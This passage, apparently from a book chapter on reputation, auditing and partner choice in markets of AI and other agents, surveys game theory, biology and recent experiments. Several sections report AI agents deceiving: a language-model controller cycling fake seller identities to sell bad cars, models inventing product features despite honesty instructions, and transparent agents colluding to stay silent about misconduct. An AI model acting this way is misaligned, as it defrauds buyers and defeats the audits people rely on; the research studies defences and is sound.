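If a lie gains an agent g = 3 and is detected with probability q = 0.5, the loss on detection, K, must be at least 6 to deter it. But if a caught liar can open a new account for only 2, the expected loss is just 1, so lying is still profitable however valuable the old account was.

Honest newcomers also have to pay K. At δ = 0.8, an honest laptop seller can expect to trade for five rounds and earn 3 in each, so a cost of 6 takes 40% of its expected income. A seller with only two laptops would gain nothing by joining.

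Friedman and Resnick proved that a loss of this kind is unavoidable in a broad setting. In their model, randomly matched agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Every agent can see the full history of every name. In each round, a fraction α of the agents leave and newcomers replace them.

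If agents can't change their names, they can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting only against those who have just broken the rules. But if they can change names freely, a defector can come back as a newcomer. The agents could respond by all defecting forever after a single defection anywhere, but then one accidental defection would end cooperation in the whole community.

In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established agents, who sometimes defect against them. If a fraction α of the agents leave each round, the average payoff per round is about 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.95 when α is 0.1. In a large population that makes occasional mistakes, no equilibrium has a noticeably higher average payoff. The loss is fairly small here because every defection is public and because established agents gain part of what the newcomers lose. When many lies go unnoticed,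 the dues have to be higher.

New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices than established ones. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched batches of vintage postcards under both his usual name and new ones. The established name raised what buyers were willing to pay by 8.1% of the selling price. At that rate, a seller who takes a buyer's money and sends nothing gains as much as the premium brings in over about 12 sales. The premium alone is therefore a rather weak deterrent, though a good name may also bring more customers.

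In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new sellers with and without complaints on their records and found that one or two negative ratings made no difference to the price. Buyers may have distrusted all new sellers about equally, in which case a new seller had little to lose from its first complaint. Friedman and Resnick cite two other studies in which negative comments did reduce prices for at least some products.

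An explicit entry fee is simpler than dues, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest traders. Friedman and Resnick prefer a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, which each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is asking and cryptographically signs the identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The holder stays anonymous but can't start again under a new one. However, somebody has to verify people's real identities, and a wrongly condemned trader can't start again either. Because software is easy to copy, the limit would have to apply to whoever controls the programs, not to each program.

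### One agent with many names

A cheat can create many identities before it is exposed and have them praise one another, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur showed why these attacks are so hard to prevent without a central authority that checks identities.

One defence against false identities is to test every identity with a task that uses up an ordinary computer's capacity, such as a difficult puzzle. An attacker with 100 times that capacity can still pass as 100 agents. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, even an attacker with modest capacity can pass them one after another and collect as many identities as it likes. Vouching doesn't solve the problem either, because if five existing members can admit a new one, an attacker with five identities can admit any number of others.

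Human sellers already use fake endorsements. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) cites research on Amazon which found that fake reviews mislead buyers and make them trust ratings less in general.

Early evidence suggests the problem is worse among AI agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registers where AI agents can list themselves and receive ratings. They collected every rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until mid-May. The register prevents owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

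| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Strangers can share a source of funds, so this evidence is circumstantial and some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. The cost of an attack doesn't depend on the flags. For the median agent, one top rating was enough to pass 90, and on Base that rating cost about 1/259 of what the median agent had received in payments. The standard includes a warning against relying on unfiltered averages and leaves building better scores to others.

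Karten and colleagues tested a similar attack in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all of them language-model agents. One deceptive controller ran three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the controller's sellers fell below 0.3, the controller retired that identity and opened a new one, which started at 0.8.

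With three names, the controller took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Those nine names made up three-quarters of the sellers, so their small share of revenue means the buyers avoided many of the bad deals. But bids also fell from about ten per round to six, probably in part because only three honest sellers were left. The generous starting score helped the controller. A lower one would have made each new name less useful to it, but would also have hurt honest newcomers.

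The researchers also trained a small model to be a more suspicious buyer. It detected 92% of the deceptive sellers, up from 88% before training. It bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so its caution probably reduced their sales too.

A more promising defence relies on payment links to trusted providers, which fake identities can't easily create. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate ratings from records of actual payments. For a given buyer, a provider earns a high rating only if chains of payments connect it to providers that the buyer already trusts. Fake identities can't create such a connection just by paying one another.

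Ramji and colleagues tested the idea with 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total, and simulated attacks on 813 buyers. To manipulate the ratings, an attacker had to spend 20% as much as those buyers had spent in total. That made manipulation about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers have chosen. The familiar drawback is that an honest newcomer has no chains of payments either.

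### Saving the betrayal for a large deal

The evil players in Ellawela's Avalon games often let early missions succeed and sabotaged a later one. A seller can similarly behave well on small sales and then cheat on a large one.

Suppose the laptop seller sells single machines honestly because, at q = 0.5, it would gain 3 from a lie but lose 4 on average. Then a company orders ten. Lying about all of them earns 30, and the seller would lose only 8 even if exposure were certain. The deterrence condition has to hold for each deal, because the seller chooses which one to cheat on. A hundred honest sales of single laptops are therefore poor evidence of how the seller will treat an order for ten.

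A cap on the size of deals keeps g below the trust at stake. Here the cap would be one laptop, or two if the buyer were certain to discover a lie. The company could still buy ten by testing each laptop before ordering the next, but batteries take weeks to test, so the order could take most of a year. Friedman and Resnick also note that starting with small deals wastes more than charging newcomers dues, because established agents receive the dues, while the value of deals that never happen is lost to everyone.

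Caps also have to withstand fake identities. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that if buyers entrust more money to agents with better ratings, an attacker who inflates its rating can steal without limit. It derives the cap from a network of trust between agents. An attacker's new identities don't raise the cap unless agents outside its control extend more trust to them.

Weighting ratings by the value of each sale helps in a different way. Suppose a seller completes 99 honest sales of $10 each and then cheats on one worth $5,000. Its record is 99% positive if every rating counts equally, but 17% positive if ratings are weighted by value. The weighting is more useful before the betrayal, when a buyer can see that the seller has handled only $990 honestly, which is little reason to trust it with $5,000. But a seller could inflate that total by trading with its own fake identities at high prices, so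 the method works only if fake trades are expensive or easy to recognise.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that an agent with a long record of honest large deals may still cheat. In its model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business, which it can either handle honestly for a fee or steal. A better reputation therefore raises both the future fees the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it can steal now. If the amount it can steal grows faster, the agent becomes more tempted to cheat as its reputation improves.

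Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles, can steal all of it, and never works again if it does. Honesty pays only if the agent expects at least 20 rounds of business, including the current one. Doubling the money it handles doesn't change that number, because the fees and the potential theft both double. But a fixed charge for a new identity deters theft less as the amounts grow.

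Gatta and colleagues consider requiring agents to put up a stake proportional to the business they handle and forfeit it if they cheat. The penalty then grows with the potential gain from cheating, but honest agents also have to lock up money, which makes honest work less profitable in the model. They also find that forcing a cheat to restart under a new name can deter cheating more than lowering its score under the old one, because a long record still attracts some business after a betrayal.

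Buyers may also check less carefully when they trust a seller, which lowers q just as the temptation grows. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a reputation penalty to compensate. Their simulated marketplace had language models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63 to 80%, even with an instruction to be honest. The platform saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. If D is the share of buyers who complain and r is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, the seller's reputation falls by

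c(1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075)

where c sets the overall severity. The first 7.5% of complaints have no effect, which protects honest sellers from mistakes. Beyond that, the same complaints cost a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none. The figure of 3.6 rests on an assumption about how much trust discourages complaints, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. To stop the models from inventing features, the researchers also added a short note whenever a seller's score fell, telling the seller to reconsider what might have lowered its reputation and sales. With the note, the models invented far fewer features when lying reduced their sales, but kept inventing them when it didn't.

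A penalty on reputation does not deter an agent that is about to leave the market. Friedman and Resnick point to a model in which agents stay honest until the end because they can sell a good name when they leave. ERC-8004 allows such sales because an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. But the new owner may buy the name only to commit one large betrayal, and customers who check the record will see the previous owner's conduct.

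## Observation, checking and audits

So far the detection probability q has been a given, but whoever runs a market can often raise it by letting agents see more.

Buyers need different evidence to detect different lies. Parcel tracking shows the seller's *act*, so it exposes a false promise to ship by Friday but not a lie about the battery. A battery test shows the *fact* the message was about, but not what the seller knew, so a seller with a faulty testing tool looks the same as a liar. If the seller is software, a buyer might also read its *program* and learn before the sale how it describes bad batteries.

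### Why a heavier penalty can mean fewer audits

Testing costs money, so suppose the platform audits a random sample of sales. A lie about a battery gains the seller g = 3. If an audit exposes it, the seller has to refund the 3 and pay a penalty F = 9. When the platform audits a fraction a of sales, a lie earns (1 − a)g − aF on average, which is zero when

**a = g/(g + F)**

Here honesty pays better than lying only if the platform audits more than 3/12, or 25%, of sales. If the test missed half of all bad batteries, this threshold would rise to 50%.

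The auditor has incentives too. Suppose an audit costs it 1 and catching a liar earns it 5. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than a fifth of sellers lie. The auditor would stop auditing if every seller were honest, and sellers would then start to lie. If they all lied, the auditor would check every sale, and they would become honest again.

This is the *inspection game*, a standard model of law enforcement. In its only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The auditor checks 25% of sales, which makes sellers indifferent between lying and being honest. Sellers lie 20% of the time, which makes the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking.

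If the platform triples the penalty to 27, the audit rate that leaves sellers indifferent between lying and honesty falls to 3/30, or 10%. But sellers still lie 20% of the time, because that rate depends only on the cost of an audit and the reward for catching a liar. Raising that reward from 5 to 10 would cut the lying rate to 10%.

People don't quite behave as the theory predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment in which 196 participants in Leipzig played a version of the inspection game for 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the penalty from 6 to 25 points should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%, but both fell, and theft fell more. Under the high penalty, inspectors checked more often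 than predicted, so thieves could expect to lose points by stealing. Rauhut and Junker suggest that people adjust only imperfectly to one another's incentives.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, modelled citizens and inspectors as simple learners who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. The penalty does not change the average crime rate over a cycle, but a very heavy penalty makes the swings so wide that almost everybody is a criminal at the peak.

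In a population of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, the cycles eventually ended because a strategy died out by chance and nobody could copy it any more. Crime almost always disappeared when the penalty was very large or barely exceeded the gain from crime, and intermediate penalties worked worst. Under a light penalty, the population tended to reach a point where every inspector inspected, and crime then died out because it no longer brought a net gain. But when inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference.

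This is a weak argument for light penalties because the agents only copied one another, so a strategy that disappeared could not return. Learners that occasionally try something new could bring back lying, or lazy inspectors, and restart the cycle.

### Committing to an audit rate

The platform can avoid the paradox by announcing its audit rate in advance and sticking to it. If it commits to a rate of 26%, a lie earns 0.74 × 3 − 0.26 × 9 = −0.12 on average, so every seller does best to be honest. Without the commitment, sellers lie 20% of the time because the auditor would stop checking if they lied any less, whereas a committed auditor keeps checking even if they do.

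Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves this for a broad class of such games, building on work by Michael Maschler. The inspector checks with the same probability as before and the inspected party earns the same, but the inspector is better off because the violations stop. A heavier penalty also becomes useful again. With F = 27, the platform can keep sellers honest by auditing just over 10% of sales, which saves money without leading to more lies.

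The commitment is hard to keep. Once all sellers are honest, every audit costs 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor is tempted to skip it. Sellers therefore need a way to verify the audit rate, and von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel" or another random device with odds that others can check. The auditor also has to make the budget last. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. The inspected party obeys the rules as long as one inspection remains, and breaks them freely after that.

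### When observers disagree about who is good

Catching a cheat damages the cheat's reputation only if other agents agree on what it did. The leading eight, the rules of judgment that can sustain cooperation among strangers, passed their original tests, which assumed that all agents share one record. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) instead gave each agent a private record and let agents miss or misread some of what others did.

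In the network of repair shops, suppose shop A misreads an event and concludes that shop B is bad. A then refuses to give B a part. The other shops still consider B good, so those that see the refusal mark A as bad. When one of them, shop C, later refuses A, any shop that missed the earlier refusal still considers A good, so it mistakes C's justified refusal for cheating and marks C as bad. The population is certain to recover from a single mistake of this kind under only four of the eight rules. Under some of the others, it can split permanently into two camps that consider each other bad.

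Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), which includes this study, shows how badly agents' judgments of each other can deteriorate. In one set of simulations, a third of the agents followed one of the leading eight strategies, a third always helped and a third never did. Bystanders saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of what they saw. Agents using stern judging, which punishes anyone who helps a bad partner, ended up rating everyone roughly at random, so they rated agents who never helped as good about half the time. Under another rule, agents came to consider everyone bad.

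Under three more rules, defectors had good ratings 31 to 42% of the time. Under these rules and stern judging, an agent with a bad rating earns a good one by refusing to help another badly rated agent, so defectors can regain good ratings by refusing one another.

When agents could also change strategy, five of the eight rules produced little cooperation. Under the other three it typically stayed below 70%.

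Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat players recover from errors, but Schmid found that it doesn't fix these rules. An observer that randomly forgives a bad act disagrees with every observer that didn't forgive it, which adds to the problem.

Graded scores work better than the labels "good" and "bad". Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels with a score, for example from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each act it approves of, subtracts one for each act it disapproves of, and treats any agent with a score of zero or above as good. An agent with a score of 5 drops only to 4 after one misread act, so its partners keep helping it. With this change, four of the eight rules kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts.

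The other four rules remained less reliable, and the model assumes that everyone uses the same scale and threshold. Tolerance also helps agents that build up a good reputation in order to exploit it. A shop with a score of 5 can cheat five times before a sixth offence takes its score below zero.

### Truth-tellers as easy targets

Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, found that adding agents that always tell the truth can make a population less honest instead of more honest.

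Their game has deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. Truth-tellers and investigators are both honest, but only investigators check what others tell them, and they give up some payoff to do so. The table shows what the agent in each row gains or loses in the main experiments.

| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
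| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

The payoffs measure an agent's advantage over the other agent. A truth-teller therefore "gains" 0.25 from an investigator, because both are honest but checking lowers the investigator's payoff. As in rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers then displace investigators because they avoid the loss from checking.

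The researchers placed 900 agents on three kinds of network. In a *lattice*, every agent has four neighbours. In a *scale-free* network, agents have about four links on average, but a few hubs have many more. In a fully connected network, every agent deals with every other agent. Agents tended to copy neighbours that did better and very occasionally switched strategy at random. On all three networks, the population cycled among the three strategies.

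The researchers then made some randomly chosen agents permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators. The others could still change, and the table shows the strongest effect on them.

| Network | Most deception with permanent truth-tellers | Most truth-telling with permanent investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 85.1%, when 13% of agents were permanent | 66.0%, at 29% |
| Scale-free | 88.8%, at 2% | 74.1%, at 1% |
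| Fully connected | about 70%, at 30% | about 80%, at 20% |

Permanent truth-tellers give deceivers an endless supply of victims who never retaliate. The payoffs suggest that truth-tellers also make checking a losing strategy, because an investigator loses 0.25 to each one it meets. Permanent investigators have the opposite effect, because they lower the payoff from deception and let other agents be honest without having to check. Like an auditor that has committed to an audit rate, they keep checking even when it no longer benefits them.

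Adding more permanent agents strengthened these effects only up to a point. On the lattice, a small number only shifted the cycle. The effect peaked when one of the three strategies stayed close to extinction for long periods, which broke the cycle in favour of deception or truth-telling. Beyond that peak, more strategies disappeared, the population almost stopped changing, and the effect weakened. On the scale-free network, the effect peaked when 1 or 2% of agents were permanent, declined, and rose to a second, lower peak at around 30%. An agent's payoff on this network is the sum over all its links, so hubs gain or lose far more than other agents. This may be why so few permanent agents had such a large effect.

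The researchers also report that a penalty for exposed deceivers didn't stop the cycles. But under their payoff formula, with the values in the table, a deceiver facing an investigator loses 0.15 × (1 − ε), where ε is the "exposure penalty". Raising ε from 0 to 0.8 therefore cuts the deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.03, so the result isn't evidence that real penalties fail.

The model also assumes that investigation always works, which favours investigators, and that agents care only about doing better than their partners, which favours deceivers. In earlier work on the same game, which the researchers cite, deception was evolutionarily stable only under that kind of rivalry, and not when agents cared solely about their own payoffs. The safest conclusion is that honest agents that believe whatever they hear can sustain deception, so someone has to check what they are told.

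### Bacteria whose work is their signal

Checking is sometimes unnecessary because cooperating is itself the signal. Many bacteria release a signal molecule. They start producing something useful to the group, such as an enzyme, only when enough of the molecule has built up around them. A bacterium could cheat by releasing the molecule, which prompts its neighbours to start producing the enzyme, and then producing none itself.

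In some species, however, the signal and the product are the same substance. *Lactococcus lactis* makes nisin, which kills competing bacteria. Each cell releases a little nisin all the time, and makes much more once it senses a lot of nisin around it.

*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues, 2024) modelled such a system with 90,000 simulated bacteria on a grid. Three genes, each on or off, determined whether a bacterium cooperated, produced extra signal and responded to others' signals. This gave eight strategies, and mutations could switch any of the genes. Cooperators gave off a basic signal with no added burden, while non-cooperators took on a burden to imitate it.

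Liars survived only where signalling and detecting signals were both a small burden, and even there they were rare. Cooperators that exaggerated their signal never became more common than new mutations alone would make them. No agent remembered, exposed or punished liars. Visibility was part of the reason lying stayed rare, but lying was also a greater burden on the liar than telling the truth was on an honest signaller, just as a warranty costs the seller of a bad battery more than the seller of a good one.

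Honest signals didn't make every bacterium cooperate. Bacteria that neither signalled nor cooperated, but benefited from others' cooperation, persisted under most conditions. They did even better when the bacteria moved around more, because cooperators then had fewer cooperative neighbours.

### Reading the other agent's program

The two shops that swap surplus stock can't trust each other's promises in a single swap, because each earns more by sending nothing. Suppose each shop hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other program's code before it acts. The shops are now choosing programs, and a *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither shop would gain by replacing its own.

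*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, a simple program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two shops that use it both send stock and earn 2 each. If one shop switches to any other program, CliqueBot sends nothing, and the shop that switched earns at most 1. Each shop can believe the other's promise to send stock without a second swap, a reputation or a fine, because it can see what the other's program will do. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a program that always defects is a best reply to another that always defects.

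CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one within a set length. No program can exploit it. It is less obvious whether two copies of DupocBot will cooperate, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on first proving that the other will cooperate.

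The two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. If there were a proof that they cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs' own logic can prove this implication, that if their cooperation is provable, then they cooperate. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, when a system can prove such an implication for a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So a proof that the copies cooperate exists, and both find it.

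These guarantees need code that another program can analyse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could analyse such code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when the remaining names in the code were scrambled as well. Models did worse on strategies that act partly at random. The test was also fairly easy because the partner never defected, so models did not have to predict how a strategy would retaliate.

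In a second experiment, Moonshot's Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other, and rewrote them after seeing the opponent's previous code. Agents instructed to deceive, including through the way they presented their code, did not do substantially better than their opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise uses language models as approximate interpreters, which respond to what the other program appears to do without requiring a formal proof. Dropping the proof makes the idea practical for more kinds of code, but it also removes the guarantee against exploitation.

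Learned networks are much harder to read than code. A trained network's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights, and a partner that has them all still can't tell what the agent will do next. Two agents could compare weights and confirm that they are copies, as CliqueBot does, but the next update to either would break the match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that could inspect one another failed to cooperate. Often an agent can't see its partner's weights, and knows only which company's model it is dealing with or how that model answers test questions.

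Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to such cases by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the level that replicator dynamics selected. They regard this partly as a danger, because two AI agents may "cooperate" by both keeping quiet when one is supposed to report the other's misconduct. An auditor and a seller that can read each other's programs could agree to overlook bad batteries, so a platform may want to let buyers see the seller's program but hide the auditor's program from the seller.

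A language-model agent is opaque to its partner, but it could write a short, readable program and delegate the decision to that program. The partner would then have to be sure that the program it was shown is the one that will run.

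## Choosing and leaving partners

*Partner choice* is the freedom to pick, refuse or leave the agents one deals with. It lets a buyer take its business elsewhere even if it can't read a seller's program or fine the seller. Sellers therefore compete to be chosen, and a seller caught lying loses future business.

### The market for partners

When organisms can choose whom they trade with, biologists call the result a *biological market*. *Biological trade and markets* illustrates the idea with a basket of cherries. The farmer and the customer both gain from the sale, but the customer will refuse it if another farmer offers a better deal. This kind of choice doesn't require thought. Evading the bobtail squid's defences takes resources that only some bacteria commit. The ones that get in produce light that the squid uses, and the arrangement is stable without a contract.

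In the laptop market so far, a distrusted seller still earned u = 1 per round, because buyers would deal with it at a low price. If honest sellers are easy to find, buyers have no reason to deal with a liar, and u falls to 0. At δ = 0.8, the seller then loses 12 from permanent distrust instead of 8. A lie worth 3 stops paying once the detection probability q reaches 0.25, instead of 0.375.

Competition can also weaken the deterrent, because it lowers what a trusted seller earns. If rivals push v down from 3 to 1.5, a seller who loses every future customer loses only 6, and q has to reach 0.5. An agent that can easily find another partner has less to fear from losing the present one. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* reports that subordinate females, which forage for the group they have joined, foraged less when they had more other groups to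 join.

### When leaving deters a liar

A seller that loses one customer may simply find another who hasn't heard about the lie. Suppose it meets one new buyer per round, and a share h of buyers have heard. Those who have heard refuse to deal with it, and the others treat it as honest. Let S be the seller's expected loss, counted from the next round. With probability h, the seller loses that round's income v and has to try again, so S = h(v + δS), which gives S = hv/(1 − δh). The lie fails to pay when

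**g ≤ qδhv/(1 − δh)**

Here q is only the chance that the cheated customer discovers the lie, because h now measures how widely the news spreads. If everyone hears it, h = 1 and the formula reduces to the deterrence condition with u = 0.

With v = 3 and δ = 0.8, a seller whose customer is certain to discover the lie loses 12 if all buyers hear about it, 4.5 if three-quarters do and 2 if half do. A lie worth 3 is therefore profitable unless at least 62.5% of buyers hear about it. If customers discover only half of all lies, that minimum rises to 83%.

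Freedom to switch can thus help cheats. The review *Game theory in biology* points out that a cheat may exploit one partner after another in quick succession. It mentions two remedies from earlier models, better detection and a cost of switching. In the laptop market, a lie worth 3 that the customer is sure to discover no longer pays if the seller must spend at least 3.75 to set up with a new buyer, even if nobody else hears of the lie. But an honest seller whose customer moves away has to pay the same amount.

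Leaving must also be worthwhile for the buyer. If a new seller would be worth 1 more per round and the buyer expects four more rounds, switching gains it 4, so it will leave only if the search costs less than 4. Where most sellers lie, a new one is unlikely to be much better, so the threat to leave is not credible. Search costs slow down a cheat that needs new victims, but they also keep existing victims from leaving.

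### Choosing is different from retaliating

A shop that retaliates by withholding stock gives up possible trade with that partner, while a buyer that switches to an honest seller gets a better laptop. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a main difference between indirect reciprocity and partner choice. Under indirect reciprocity, an observer makes a sacrifice to reward someone who helped others, whereas under partner choice it picks a helpful partner because it expects to profit from the relationship.

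Partner choice avoids a problem with image scoring, in which an agent that refuses to help a cheat gets a bad record itself. An agent that can choose whom to help can give to a good partner instead of refusing a bad one. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) modelled both random pairing and partner choice. With random pairs, image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection. When agents could choose anyone in their group, cooperation was almost at its maximum.

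Partner choice also makes agents compete over how much they help. Under image scoring, an agent only needs a good record, but to be chosen as a partner it has to look better than its rivals. Roberts and colleagues cite experiments in which people contributed more to a group when others could see their contributions, and more still when they knew that others would later choose partners. They also cite evidence that competition for partners leads people to share honest gossip, which is more directly relevant to truth-telling.

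A record of past behavior may do little unless agents compete to be chosen as partners. *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2016) reports web experiments in which defectors did not start cooperating just to get a good reputation, but a substantial proportion did when their reputation determined whether others would select them.

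All of this applies to conduct that others can see. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) shows mathematically that agents give more visible help but less hidden help when they can easily replace their partners. An agent that can't replace its partner has a stake in keeping that partner well, so it helps even when nobody is watching. By the same logic, a seller with many possible customers might be more careful about promises that buyers can check and less careful about batteries that they can't check.

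### Vigilant choosers and honest candidates

If choosers look only at past acts, a selfish agent can behave well whenever it expects someone to find out. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) argues that this was a poor strategy for our ancestors because the people choosing partners also judged motives, an ability it calls *strategic vigilance*. The paper uses "honesty" broadly to mean keeping to social rules, including not lying, at some disadvantage to oneself.

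The argument starts from the gains people could make by working together. They did better if they could tell good partners from bad ones, so vigilance spread, and candidates had to convince choosers that they were good partners. Purely calculating candidates would cheat whenever cheating seemed safe, but they would sometimes be wrong, and one mistake could get them expelled from the group. Choosers would also trust them less if they could see that they were calculating. If choosers were good enough at detecting this, really caring about honesty was the best way to appear to care about it.

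The paper uses this to explain why people in experiments tend to cheat when they benefit from it, but only by small amounts. It proposes that people judge themselves roughly as a vigilant partner would, and can cheat a little while still thinking of themselves as good partners. It also cites a study of the Martu in Australia, which found that people most often chose to hunt with the most generous hunters rather than the most skilled.

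This is a hypothesis about human evolution, and it depends on choosers being able to recognise motives. If candidates can easily imitate sincerity, choosers' vigilance selects for good imitators.

### Reinforcement learners that choose their partners

The Q-learning agents in the 2021 reputation experiment met partners at random and mostly defected, even when the public record was perfect. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) had earlier let 20 such agents choose their partners in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 4 while its partner earned 0. In every round, each agent saw the last move of all the others and picked one to play with, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. Each agent had one neural network for choosing and another for playing,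 and its only reward was its own payoff.

Over 14 runs, the agents went through the same phases.

| Training episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | They defect, because they don't yet choose partners well enough for cooperation to attract anyone |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | They pick partners that have just cooperated, and defect against them |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | Cooperators start to retaliate against defectors, so exploitation falls and mutual cooperation rises |
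| 10,000 to 15,000 | Most agents adopt tit-for-tat, and mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome |

When agents could choose their partners, a large majority of encounters ended in mutual cooperation after 15,000 episodes, and about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. With random partners, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

At first, being able to choose partners didn't stop agents from defecting, and it helped defectors find victims. Cooperation took over only when agents also learned to retaliate. Fewer others chose an agent that had just punished a defector, because its last move was "defect". During the third phase, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, but they depended on the others to keep defectors in check. Agents that rarely tried random moves failed to reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes, while those that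 often did went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether 32 agents would cooperate more if they knew more about each other's past moves. Showing the last five or ten moves instead of one made no significant difference to the final level of cooperation, but the agents took about twice as long to reach it. The longer record let defectors distinguish agents that always cooperated from those that retaliated. When a victim began to retaliate, the defectors moved on to another.

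Telling agents exactly whom they were playing was more harmful. With a record of only one move, the share of encounters that ended in mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues suggest that identities made learning easier for defectors. A defector is rarely chosen by others, so it only has to learn to exploit the partner it picks. A popular cooperator meets many agents and has to learn separately which ones to punish. With five or ten moves on record, agents relied less on identity, and the share of mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

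The agents in both experiments sent no messages. A chooser saw what a candidate had done, and the candidate could not misreport it.

### Cutting ties in networks

In a network, agents can also leave partners. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (2016) models this with agents on a grid. From time to time, an agent cuts its link to the partner with the worst reputation and connects to one with a better reputation, but it can't cut links to its closest neighbours.

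Even a little partner choice can have a large effect. In *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game* (2014), groups chose a small percentage of their members by reputation. Agents with good records got into many groups, while defectors were excluded and died out within ten generations. Full cooperation survived even in larger groups, where it usually breaks down. The paper concludes that partner choice makes "deception" unprofitable, but by deception it means failing to contribute, and the agents' records were public.

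Choosing or leaving a partner requires some information. In one set of experiments, people played a prisoner's dilemma and could cut links and propose new ones in every round. Cooperation was close to its maximum after two or three rounds, whether or not players could see the reputations of possible new partners. The experimenters attributed this to the freedom to change partners rather than to reputation. *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018) objects that even in the "no reputation" condition, players knew the last move of each current partner. They could use this to decide which partners to leave, but not which new ones to approach.

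### When the client sees only the bids

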